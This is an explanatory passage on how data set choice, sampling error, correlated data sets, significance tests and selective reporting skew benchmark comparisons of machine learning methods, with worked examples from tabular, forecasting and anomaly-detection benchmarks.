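Grinsztajn and colleagues selected 45 data sets, mostly from OpenML, using unusually explicit rules. Each data set had to have at least 3,000 examples, at least four columns and more than ten times as many examples as columns. They excluded images, time series, artificial puzzles and the easy data sets described above. They also removed missing values and any categorical column with more than 20 values, reduced every classification problem to two classes of equal size, and cut larger training sets to 10,000 examples. Trees beat neural networks on these data sets at every amount of tuning, up to about 400 settings tried per data set.

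To find the cause, the researchers then smoothed the labels in the training data, so that similar examples had more similar labels. This markedly lowered the accuracy of the tree-based methods but barely changed that of the networks. The tree-based methods evidently lead partly because they learn abrupt patterns better than networks do. The size of their lead in any collection therefore depends on how many of its problems contain such patterns.

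McElfresh and colleagues objected that these filters had hidden a difference between the methods. In their own 176 data sets, which had between 32 and about a million examples, they found that boosted trees did much better than networks on irregular tables, where some columns are highly skewed or contain many extreme values. If the filters of 2022 removed such tables, they put the trees at a disadvantage, yet the trees still did better than the networks. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledged that the filters also made the study more controlled.

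They also thought that the dispute was overblown. On about a third of the data sets, light tuning of one method improved the score more than the choice between the two families did. Nearly all of the 19 methods came first on at least one data set and last on another. The advantage of one family over the other therefore varies widely between data sets, so any rule for choosing data sets that is related to this advantage can strongly bias the comparison.

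The age of the data sets may matter too. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) gathered 187 classification data sets from recent papers on neural networks for tabular data and found that half were more than 20 years old. They sorted the data sets by age and ranked 11 methods on each window of ten consecutive data sets. Four tree-based methods took first place at various points between 1998 and 2012, and a neural network led around 2014. With only ten data sets in each window, chance could produce many such changes, so this is weak evidence that age itself favours a method. But it shows that papers using different small selections could easily reach opposite conclusions.

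#### OmniTabBench

In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the dispute with a far larger collection. They downloaded 8,558 data sets from OpenML, Kaggle and UCI, and had a language model identify the usable ones and the column to predict in each. After they applied size limits and removed duplicates, 3,847 remained. They then kept only those on which at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9, which left 3,030. The score was F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms) for classification and R² (the share of variation explained) for regression.

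The four models used in the filter were also in the comparison, so the filter depends on the results. Unlike the TabBench-Indus rule, it does not single out one family, because the four include boosted trees, neural networks and a newer kind of model. It mainly removes data sets on which all four do very well or very badly, which probably include many near-ties.

The newer model was TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Developers train such a model once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and it then makes predictions on a new table by reading the labelled rows as context, without further training. The version in this study could handle up to 10,000 examples and 500 columns, so Jiang and colleagues compared the three families on the 1,815 data sets within those limits. TabPFN had the best score on 34.5% of them, neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. Differences this small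 across 1,815 data sets could easily be due to chance.

This comparison included only tables that TabPFN can handle, which favours TabPFN. But it represented each of the other families by whichever of its models scored best on the data set, which favours those families because TabPFN had only one attempt. When the models were ranked separately, TabPFN had the best mean rank. The near-tie between families is therefore poor evidence that TabPFN was no better than a single tree program or network.

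The three families won on noticeably different data sets:

| Family with the best score | Average number of rows | Average share of categorical columns | Average skewness of numeric columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Neural networks | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |

The link between skewed columns and boosted trees agrees with the earlier finding, but the other two results fit the older studies less well. XGBoost had gained on ResNet as data sets grew, whereas the networks tested by Jiang and colleagues won on the largest tables. Networks also won on the tables with the most categorical columns, although in 2022 they had trailed by more on tables with categories. Jiang and colleagues used different models, did not tune them, and treated numeric columns with few distinct values as categorical. An inclusion rule that favours networks in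 one study may thus work against them in another, so we cannot assume that a rule always favours the same family of methods.

Jiang and colleagues also drew random subsets of OmniTabBench, 20 of each size. With fewer than 50 data sets, a tree program or a neural network sometimes ranked first, although TabPFN was best on average. The ranks became more stable as the subsets grew. This is a good argument against small collections, but larger subsets only bring the ranks closer to those for the whole of OmniTabBench. If its sources hold too few large company databases, for example, every subset is likely to have too few as well.

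#### Tabular foundation models in 2026

Foundation models have since overtaken both older families on the standard benchmarks. Neuralk-AI reports that they topped TabArena's 109-entry leaderboard on 16 November 2026, ahead of tuned tree ensembles. TabArena consists mostly of small and medium-sized tables with independent rows, and foundation models do best on tables of this kind.

Purucker and colleagues built a broader collection, BeyondArena, to test how far this success extends. They reviewed 1,128 data sets and kept 142, including some with time-ordered or grouped splits. According to *TabAbax* (2026), the technical report on another foundation model, 27 of the 142 have more than 100,000 rows, compared with two of TabArena's 51. In June 2026 the best foundation models were competitive or better on BeyondArena's smaller data sets but trailed tuned trees and conventional neural networks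 on large tables and grouped data.

Several of these properties occur together. To separate their effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the rank of the best foundation model on each data set from the type of split, the size, the number of columns and the types of column. Only grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows had a significant effect. Foundation models had seemed weak on time-ordered data largely because 57% of the time-ordered data sets were that large, compared with 8% of the others. OmniTabBench's table of winners considers one property at a time, so the differences it shows may also be due to other properties.

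The gap has narrowed since June. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, ranks the model first overall on both collections. Tuned conventional networks still lead on BeyondArena's grouped, time-ordered and large data sets, but on grouped and time-ordered data sets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best older methods. Prior Labs had adjusted the model's artificial training tables towards grouped data, wide tables and columns with many categories. Salzberg's worry about methods designed for a repository applies to some extent, but practitioners often have tables of these types.

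The model's win rates also reflect the make-up of the two collections. The strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best method that was not a foundation model in 96% of comparisons on TabArena and 79% on BeyondArena. Part of the difference may come from the opponents, since the best such method was not necessarily the same on both. With a win rate of 96%, the model would be very unlikely to lose more often than it won if the proportions of the problems in TabArena changed. But TabArena's results are no evidence of how the model performs on kinds of problem that the collection leaves out.

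Results from a single field are less clear-cut. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical data sets. At least one foundation model ranked in the top five on 88 data sets, at least one tree-based method on 57, and at least one conventional neural network on 48. But there were no statistically significant differences among the ten models with the best mean ranks, which included CatBoost, LightGBM and two conventional networks. The study used earlier foundation models, such as TabPFN-2.5, so it does not show whether biomedical data are harder for current ones.

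Whether trees or neural networks performed better thus depended on the data sets and on the generation of models. For tables with up to 100,000 independent rows, current foundation models are the best choice on average. For much larger tables, a tuned conventional network is still competitive with them.

### Periodic and weakly linked series in forecasting

Researchers who forecast many steps ahead usually test their methods on nine data sets, which cover electricity, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. Four of the nine contain measurements from electricity transformers in just two counties, with one hourly and one 15-minute data set for each county.

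Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that these data sets favour simple models because most of them repeat strongly. Traffic has a daily and a weekly cycle, and the cycle continues from the training period into the test period. A series of this kind is roughly the sum of two parts,

$$X(t)=P(t)+T(t),\qquad P(t)=P(t+w),$$

where $P$ repeats every $w$ steps and $T$ is a slower trend. Once a model has accounted for $P$, it has only the trend left to learn, for which a very small network may be enough. In 2022 a set of one-layer linear models beat the leading transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on all nine data sets. A later model with fewer than 1,000 parameters has also done about as well as much larger ones.

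The periodicity explains why simple models do well on this collection, but the collection is biased towards them only if complex models do relatively better on other series. This is not true of every series without cycles. The best forecast for a pure random walk, for example, is the latest value, so a complex model cannot improve on it. Showing a bias therefore requires comparing the models on other kinds of data.

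In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues examined a related property, the links between series. A forecasting data set usually contains several series, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. A single-series model predicts each one from its own past, while a multi-series model also uses the others. The researchers built both versions of four models and compared them on seven of the standard data sets and on six simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, in which each variable directly affects the others.

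They measured the links with the Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps forecast a second series better than the second series' own past does alone. Its statistic, $F$, is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, divided by the remaining squared error per degree of freedom. A value near 1 means that the first series adds little or nothing to the forecast.

| | Seven standard data sets | Six simulated systems |
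|---|---|---|
| Average $F$, using the past 96 steps | 1.4 | 88.5 |
| Pairs of series with a significant link | 45% | 68% |
| Wins for the single-series version | 21 of 28 | 6 of 24 |
| Mean rank of DLinear, a linear model, among 10 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

The standard collection favours the single-series versions because it consists mainly of weakly linked series. These versions won 75% of the comparisons on weakly linked data but 25% on strongly linked data. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds, the two versions would tie. DLinear fell from the middle of the field to last place on five of the six simulated systems.

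The simulated systems are no more representative, however. Abdelmalak and colleagues chose them because their variables were strongly linked and their behaviour was hard to predict, which favours multi-series models. Unlike the standard data sets, the systems are also chaotic, free of measurement noise and without calendar cycles, so it is unclear how much of DLinear's fall comes from the links between variables. The results show that the winner depends on the type of data, but not how often forecasters meet each type.

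Many papers let every model see only the past 96 steps, which partly hid the advantage of single-series models on the standard data sets. When Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned this window, 96 steps worked best for single-series models in only 11% of cases, whereas either 96 or 192 worked best for multi-series models in 55%. The fixed window thus favoured multi-series models on data sets that favoured single-series ones. Two biases that partly cancel can make a benchmark look fair, and correcting only one of them may make the comparison less accurate.

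### When a filter is legitimate

A filter causes no bias by itself if researchers limit their claim to the problems that pass it. The population in the formula then contains only those problems, and if they all have the same chance of entering the collection, the covariance is zero. Kohli and colleagues make this point about studies of small or purely numeric data sets. Two papers do not contradict each other if one finds that method A is better on small data sets and the other finds that method B is better on large ones.

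Grinsztajn and colleagues can use this defence for most of their rules. They wanted to isolate the difficulties specific to tables, and in their abstract they limit the main claim to medium-sized data sets of about 10,000 examples. Excluding images was also right for that purpose. Some collections still contain photographs of handwritten digits stored as tables of pixels, although Kohli and colleagues point out that specialised image networks do far better on them. These data sets fall outside the target population, so removing them makes the collection more representative.

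Neuralk-AI similarly reports results on the 103 BeyondArena data sets with random splits, because its models do not account for time or groups. Its main open model, Seldon, ranks second on these and fourth on all 142. The first ranking is the relevant one for Alice. Neither is ideal for Bob, who needs to predict future frauds, because all of the 103 data sets and most of the 142 have random splits.

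Limiting a claim in this way helps readers only if they can tell whether their own problem passes the filter. They can easily check the number of rows and the types of column. They cannot tell whether boosted trees will score near the maximum until they have tried them. The rule for TabBench-Indus therefore fits a company that already uses boosted trees, finds the results disappointing and wonders whether to try something else. It does not fit a company that is choosing its first method. (If researchers apply such a rule to the same scores that they later compare, they also select the data sets on which trees were merely unlucky.)

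Even a filter that matches the target doesn't determine what proportion of the collection each kind of problem makes up. Purucker and colleagues acknowledge that their 142 data sets over-represent some kinds of problem and under-represent others in the overall ranking. Readers who know the right proportions can reweight the results, but they can't do this for problems that a filter has removed, because there are no results to reweight.

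## How chance and selective choice pick winners in small collections

A small collection can favour the wrong method by chance, because one method's average advantage over another depends on which data sets the researchers happen to draw. This sampling error changes direction from draw to draw and averages out to zero over many draws. Bias from an inclusion rule shifts every collection built under that rule in the same direction, so it can favour the wrong method however many data sets the rule lets in.

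The average advantage over $n$ independently drawn data sets has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured advantage across data sets. Suppose $s$ is 4 points and A's true advantage is 0.5 points. With 16 data sets, the standard error is 1.0, twice the true advantage. It takes 256 data sets for the true advantage to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured advantage will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors requires about 500 data sets.

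The table below shows how often B, the worse method, comes out ahead. The last column assumes an inclusion rule that shifts the average by one point in B's favour.

| Data sets | Standard error | B leads, random draws | B leads, biased source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 31% | 69% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 16% | 84% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

A larger collection makes the right answer more likely when the draws are random, but it makes the wrong answer almost certain when they come from the biased source, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays at one point.

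Chance also exaggerates the leads that researchers notice. With 16 data sets, a lead is significant in a standard t-test only if it exceeds about 2.1 points, so any significant lead for A is more than four times its true advantage. Comparing many methods also inflates the winner's lead. If ten methods are equally good and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1.0, the top scorer will beat the average by about 1.1 points through luck alone.

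### Related data sets

The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ holds only if the data sets are independent. Many collections contain families of data sets, such as several tables from one agency or several versions of one problem. A method that does unusually well on one member of a family will probably do well on the others, so each further member adds less information than an unrelated data set would.

Suppose that a collection of $n$ data sets consists of equal families of $m$, and that the advantages of two members of the same family have a correlation of $r$. The collection then carries as much information about the average advantage as

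$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent data sets. Forty data sets in ten families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, give 40/2.5, or 16. If $s$ is again 4 points, the standard error is 1.0, while a researcher who treats all forty as independent will report 0.63. Enlarging the families hardly helps. With ten members in each, the collection has 100 data sets but an effective number of only 18, and however large the ten families grow, the effective number never exceeds 20.

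In a comparison of methods, the relevant correlation between datasets is in one method's advantage over another, not in the scores themselves. Two tables of hospital data may both be difficult for every method but favour different ones, and they then count as nearly independent.

Families of related data sets are common in practice. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compared two simple probabilistic classifiers on 54 UCI data sets, including three versions of an artificial puzzle called Monk's problem, three data sets on solar flares and two on squash. The classifiers differed significantly on 19 of the 54, including four of the six puzzle and solar flare data sets. In a more extreme case, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues took five problems from one table of Pittsburgh bridges, so all five share the same examples.

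### What the significance tests assume

Researchers often use a significance test to judge whether a lead could be due to chance. Since 2006, many have followed Demšar's advice to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods and the Friedman test for more than two.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the data sets from the smallest advantage to the largest, ignoring which method won. The researcher then adds up the ranks of the data sets that each method won, dividing the ranks of tied data sets between the two methods. For tuned and untuned C4.5 on the 14 data sets shown earlier, the sums are 93 and 12. If the two versions were equally good, the smaller sum would be 21 or less at most 5% of the time, so Demšar concludes that they differ. The test takes some account of the size of each advantage, but one extreme data set cannot dominate the result, as it can in a t-test.

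The Friedman test ranks all the methods on each data set and checks whether their mean ranks are further apart than chance would explain. Demšar's four versions of C4.5 had mean ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, which was enough to reject the hypothesis that all four are equally good. To find out which versions differ, he used a follow-up test, the Nemenyi test. It requires two mean ranks to differ by at least

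$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods and $q$ is a constant that allows for the number of pairs. With four methods and 14 data sets, this critical difference is 1.25 at the 5% level. The largest gap was 1.18, so the test could not establish a difference between any two versions, including the pair that the Wilcoxon test had separated.

Another weakness of the follow-up test is that it uses mean ranks, so adding a method can change the result for two others whose scores stay the same. To avoid this, *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends testing each pair on its own scores and correcting for the number of pairs. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection for classifying time series, takes this approach with Wilcoxon tests.

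Neither of Demšar's tests assumes, as the t-test does, that the advantages are normally distributed, but both still make assumptions about sampling. The Wilcoxon test requires random, independent pairs of scores whose differences are symmetrically distributed, according to *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025). *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) notes that the Friedman test also requires independent data sets.

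Related data sets violate the independence assumption. In the example of forty data sets in ten families, a t-test that treats all forty as independent has a false alarm rate of more than 20% instead of the intended 5%.

A comparison can mislead even when the data sets are independent, if the rule for including them is biased. In the earlier example of two types of problem, A won on 30% of the population but on 80% of the collection. Suppose researchers draw 25 data sets independently from the same biased source and count wins. A has an 89% chance of winning on at least 18, which is enough for significance at the 5% level, although B is better in the population.

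*The UCR Time Series Archive* attributes many problems with t-tests in machine learning to collections of twenty or fewer data sets, and argues that these problems largely disappear above 30. That holds for problems caused by the shape of the distribution, since averages of many independent values are approximately normal, but not for those caused by related data sets or a biased source.

A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues point out that two methods are practically never exactly equal, so with enough data the difference between them will become significant. In their example from a single hepatitis data set, the p-value for the difference between two classifiers was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, although the difference was below one percentage point.

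The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that two methods are equal. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, avoided this by setting a threshold below which a difference has no practical importance. He took most of the data sets from the study of 179 classifiers, converted them all to two-class problems and compared one or a few programs from each family. Random forests, boosted trees and a support vector machine were the top three, with no significant differences between them. Wainer set the threshold at 1.12 percentage points of error and estimated that the differences between the three were very probably smaller. This is more useful than a ranking, because practitioners can see from it that the order of the top three hardly matters on data sets like these.

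### How closely a ranking matches the population

*STRABLE* (2026) estimates how far sampling error distorts a whole ranking. It introduces a collection of 108 tables that contain text, such as names, codes and descriptions, and compares 445 pipelines on them. Most of the pipelines combine a way of turning text into numbers with a learning method.

The researchers repeatedly drew two separate groups of 54 tables and ranked the pipelines on each. The two rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.86, which means about 7% of the pairs of pipelines switched order. They then used a statistical model to extend the result to larger collections. Rankings from two collections of 108 tables should have a correlation of about 0.90. The ranking from one such collection should have a correlation of about 0.93 with the ranking over the whole population, with 3.5% of the pairs in the wrong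 order. The second correlation is higher because only one of the two rankings contains sampling error.

The model treats each average as normally distributed, so the probability that $n$ data sets put two methods in the right order is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an advantage of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 4, the probability is 69% with 16 data sets and 90% with 108.

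The same formula shows that a weaker method can be more likely than the second-best one to beat the best method in a small collection. Suppose the second-best method trails the best by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points across data sets, and a weaker method trails by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 20. In collections of 16 data sets, the second-best method finishes ahead of the best one 16% of the time and the weaker method 21% of the time. A method that is excellent on some problems and poor on others can therefore be more likely to win a small benchmark than a consistently good one.

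The estimate of 0.93 depends on the 108 tables being independent draws from one population. They come from only 33 sources, and all 18 tables on infrastructure come from two of these. A random split usually puts tables from the same source in both groups, which makes the two rankings agree more than they would if two teams had used different sources. If the 33 sources supplied equal numbers of tables, and the advantages within a source had a correlation of 0.5, the 108 tables would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, so 0.93 is best read as an optimistic estimate.

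The calculation also applies only to the population that the researchers' selection procedure represents. They chose tables mainly from open-data providers, and free text is the most frequent type of text column in only five of the 108. When they ranked the pipelines separately on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.09. A population with many more long texts could therefore have a very different ranking, and a high correlation between random halves of this collection does not rule that out.

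### Seven anomaly detectors on 690 data sets

In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared how much the choice of data sets and three other decisions affect a ranking. Anomaly detection means finding unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments or failing machines. The study covered seven fast algorithms and 690 data sets, with at most 5,000 training and 5,000 test examples from each.

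The researchers varied the data sets, the performance measure, the algorithms' settings and the random seeds (numbers that determine an algorithm's random steps) one at a time. They simulated 100 random choices for each. They used 100 randomly selected data sets, except when studying the effect of the number of data sets, where they compared selections of 25, 100 and 400. They measured instability as the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across these choices, averaged over the seven algorithms.

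The choice of data sets and the algorithms' settings changed the ranking most. The performance measure had a smaller effect, and the random seeds had almost none. Many papers repeat each run with several seeds, which is good practice but addresses the smallest of these four sources of instability.

The instability was about 0.34 ranks, more than the average gap of 0.25 ranks between adjacent algorithms in the ranking. Average ranks ran from 3.37 for the best algorithm, nearest neighbours, to 4.88 for the worst, a method based on clusters. Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the configurations tested. Klüttermann and colleagues report that they needed at most eight random configurations to find one in which a given competitive algorithm won.

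A lucky choice of data sets can put one good method ahead of other good ones, but in this study it almost never put a weak method first. The cluster-based method never came first, and a histogram-based method did so in only one of 1,016 configurations.

Instability fell as the number of data sets grew, then levelled off because the other decisions still affected the ranking. Klüttermann and colleagues estimate that about 200 data sets reduce it to 0.2 ranks, and recommend using at least that many. Their method probably understates the sampling error in large collections. Two random selections of 25 from the 690 data sets share only about one, but two selections of 400 share about 232, so they agree partly because they overlap. The recommended number also depends on how similarly the methods perform, so it is not a general rule. For example, random subsets of OmniTabBench gave fairly stable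 winners at smaller sizes.

### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) popularised the idea that the choice of tasks decides the winner. It reanalysed the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

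They found the same problem in the Long Range Arena, which compares neural networks that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined. They also reported four rankings that each left out one of these tasks, and the winner changed in two of them.

VTAB divides its 19 image tasks into natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on it and found that the best model differed between the three groups. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking. Some tasks are also related. Two use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting the objects and the other for judging distance, so these pictures enter the average twice.

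The argument does not depend on these particular models, which are long out of date. When a benchmark has eight tasks and the best models have similar scores, replacing a few tasks with equally reasonable ones can change the winner. The analysis may understate the problem, because two random sets of four tasks drawn from the same eight share two tasks on average.

### Selective choice

The winners described so far in this section won by chance. Selective choice occurs when the results, or a researcher's expectations about them, influence which data sets a paper reports. It turns sampling error into bias, because a researcher who can choose among outcomes will tend to keep the lucky ones.

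Researchers can choose data sets selectively without meaning to mislead. One may drop a data set as unsuitable after a bad result but would have kept it after a good one. Another may keep changing a new method until it works on four data sets and then report those four. Dehghani and colleagues describe this problem in research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films. The field had no standard data sets, test splits or performance measures, so researchers could, "potentially unknowingly", find experiments that suited their models. They add that researchers sometimes leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid negative reviews.

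Selective choice can make one of two equally good methods look significantly better. Suppose that A and B are equally good on average and that A's advantage over B is normally distributed across data sets, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher runs both on ten data sets and reports the four on which A does best. A's advantages on those four will typically be about +6.2, +4.0, +2.6 and +1.5 points. Their average is +3.6 points, and a t-test on them is significant at the 5% level. The reported numbers would all be correct, but A's expected advantage on four new data sets would be zero.

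Demšar built selective choice into his experiments in order to study the tests. He measured several methods on 40 UCI data sets and then repeatedly drew ten of them, giving each a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}},$$

where $d$ is one method's advantage on that data set and $k$ sets the strength of the preference. At $k=0$ the draw is purely random. At $k=15$, a data set on which the method leads by ten percentage points is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one on which it trails by ten. Raising $k$ let him make two methods look more different without changing either of them. He pointed out that using this procedure in a real evaluation would be cheating. But a significance test cannot detect it, because the test uses only the scores of the data sets that remain.

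#### Choosing four forecasting data sets

Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, examined how much an author could influence a comparison by choosing data sets selectively. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets from areas such as tourism, road traffic and retail sales. Seven of the methods were classical, such as exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent values, and six were neural networks. They ranked the methods by average percentage error on different subsets of the data sets and checked which methods ranked first on at least one subset of a given size.

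With four data sets, a typical number in this field, six of the 13 methods (46%) could be presented as the best and ten (77%) as among the top three.

| Data sets reported | Methods that could be presented as best | Methods that could be presented as top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Roque and colleagues report that the risk of naming the wrong method as best fell by about 40% when the number of data sets rose from three to six. The risk fell even though there are 1,716 ways to choose six data sets from 13 and only 286 to choose three. A larger selection has to include more data sets on which a mediocre method does badly. However, part of the decline is automatic, because only one selection is possible when all 13 data sets are used.

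Selective choice helped some methods much more than others. Exponential smoothing and the neural network NHITS had the best median ranks over all the data sets. Two other networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set. An author could still have presented Informer as the best method by choosing a collection of up to five data sets, and TCN by choosing up to six. Because the ranks of such methods vary so much between data sets, they gain the most from selective choice and can also win small benchmarks by luck.

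The 46% figure is the share of methods for which at least one of the 715 possible selections of four data sets is favourable, and finding that selection may require searching through all of them. It does not mean that 46% of published winners are false, or that a random choice of four data sets picks the wrong winner 46% of the time. Roque and colleagues blur this distinction by defining cherry-picking to include both random and deliberate selection. Their experiment is good evidence that authors can support almost any reasonable method by choosing which four data sets to use, but it gives no evidence about how often they do this.

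Requiring papers to report more data sets would limit selective choice only if authors could not draw on a larger pool. In the example of two equally good methods, reporting the best four of ten data sets creates an apparent advantage of 3.6 points. Reporting the best 20 of 100 raises it to about 5.5 points, because the author discards 80% of the results instead of 60%. The paper with 20 data sets would look more thorough, and its p-value would be far smaller.

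## Why data sets explain more of the scores than methods do

In statistical breakdowns of benchmark scores, data sets usually account for most of the variation and methods for very little. It does not follow that the choice of method hardly matters, although some researchers draw that conclusion.

Data sets explain more of the scores than methods do because some labels are far easier to predict than others, while the methods in a comparison tend to be similar in quality. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tabular foundation models on 160 classification data sets. The models' median accuracies all lay between 89.0% and 90.5%. But one model, TabPFN-3.5, scored below 78.5% on a quarter of the data sets and above 97.0% on another quarter. Accuracy was typically low on data sets where similar examples often had different labels, which makes prediction hard for any method.

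### Splitting a score into its parts

Suppose that methods A and B have the following accuracies on three data sets.

| Data set | A | B | Mean | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93 | 94 | +2 |
| 2 | 80 | 78 | 79 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 | 60.5 | −1 |
| **Mean** | 78.33 | 77.33 | 77.83 | +1 |

The usual analysis treats the score of method $m$ on data set $d$ as the sum of four parts:

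$$y_{dm}=\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, 77.83. The data-set effect $a_d$ is the mean score on data set $d$ minus the grand mean, and the method effect $b_m$ is the mean score of method $m$ minus the grand mean. The interaction $c_{dm}$ is the remainder. For A on the first data set, the sum is 77.83 + 16.17 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 95. On the third it is 77.83 − 17.33 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 60, and the interaction is negative because A does worse there, relative to the other methods, than it does on average.

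In a complete table, where every method has a score on every data set, the squared deviations from the grand mean split exactly into three sums. With $D$ data sets and $M$ methods,

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{d}(y_{dm}-\mu)^2=D\sum_m b_m^2+M\sum_d a_d^2+\sum_{m}\sum_{d}c_{dm}^2 .$$

A factor's variance share, also called eta squared, is its sum divided by the total on the left.

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Variance share |
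|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 2 × (16.17² + 1.17² + 17.33²) | 1,126.3 | 99.60% |
| Methods | 3 × (0.5² + 0.5²) | 1.5 | 0.13% |
| Interaction | 2 × (0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) | 3.0 | 0.27% |

Now suppose A leads by exactly one point on every data set, scoring 94.5, 79.5 and 61 against 93.5, 78.5 and 60. The interaction disappears, but the methods' share is still 0.13%, even though A always wins.

Real tables show the same pattern. In Demšar's comparison of tuned and untuned C4.5 on 14 data sets, the data sets account for 99.3% of the variation in AUC, the interaction between data set and version for 0.4%, and the difference between the two versions for less than 0.3%. Tuning still raised the mean AUC by 2.8 standard errors.

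### Why paired comparisons are unaffected

The data-set effect raises or lowers both methods' scores by the same amount, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$y_{dA}-y_{dB}=(b_A-b_B)+(c_{dA}-c_{dB}).$$

If the third data set had been 20 points easier for both methods, data sets would have explained a different share of the variation in scores, but A would still have trailed by one point there. A large share therefore does not bias a paired comparison when both methods are scored on every data set.

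Large differences between data sets do not make the comparison of methods less precise. The advantages of 2, 2 and −1 have a mean of 1 and a standard error of 1, so the paired t-statistic is 1. Analysis of variance gives the same result. It divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (the number of values in it that can vary freely), then divides the figure for methods by the figure for interaction. This gives (1.5/1)/(3.0/2) = 1, which is the square of the t-statistic. The sum of squares for data sets, 1,126.3, does not enter this calculation.

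Another weakness of eta squared is that it counts chance differences. With an interaction of this size, the methods' sum of squares would average 1.5 even if A and B were equally good in the population. Omega squared corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected by chance, which reduces the methods' share to zero in this example. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of alignment benchmarks for language models, uses eta squared to divide up all the variation, because those shares add up to 100%, and omega squared to show how much each factor explains by itself. It also analyses each benchmark separately, so that differences in difficulty between benchmarks cannot hide the effects of the other factors.

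### Why the share does not measure importance

The share of the variation in scores that methods explain depends on how much the chosen data sets differ in difficulty and on which other methods are included. In the table below, method A's advantages over method B are always 2, 2 and −1.

| Version of the example | Data sets | Methods | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with data-set means of 94, 79 and 60.5 | 99.6% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
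| Data sets of similar difficulty, with means of 80, 79 and 78 | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Original data sets, plus a third method that always scores 20 points below the mean of A and B | 68% | 32% | 0.1% |

The methods' share rises from 0.13% to 18% or 32%, although the choice between A and B is the same in each case. The advantage itself is a better guide to whether this choice matters. A bank that predicts loan repayments can choose its method but cannot swap its loans for an easier data set. One extra percentage point of accuracy gives it 100 more correct predictions in every 10,000.

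Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* warns that the share of variance explained measures an effect relative to how much the subjects vary, not by an absolute standard. It cites a 1996 demonstration that a sex bias explaining only 1% of the variance in promotions could lead to large differences between the proportions of men and women in a company's senior positions.

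A recent benchmark of survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death, shows how easily researchers can misread these shares of variance. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 49 data sets. Differences between data sets explained 67.4% of the variance in one score, the C-index, which measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two subjects will have the event first. The method, the tuning criterion and four measured features of the data sets together explained 23%. The paper concludes that for practitioners who mainly want a correct ordering, the choice of algorithm "seems less important", except on data sets with many examples or variables.

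The 67.4% does not support this conclusion, because it would have been lower on data sets of more equal difficulty. The paper has better evidence in its finding that the C-index usually varies little between methods on the same data set. Even so, the best choice depended on the problem. DeepHit, a neural network, ranked near the bottom on data sets with fewer than 5,000 examples and first on larger ones. (Part of this change may be due to the rule that methods which failed on a large data set received the worst rank there.)

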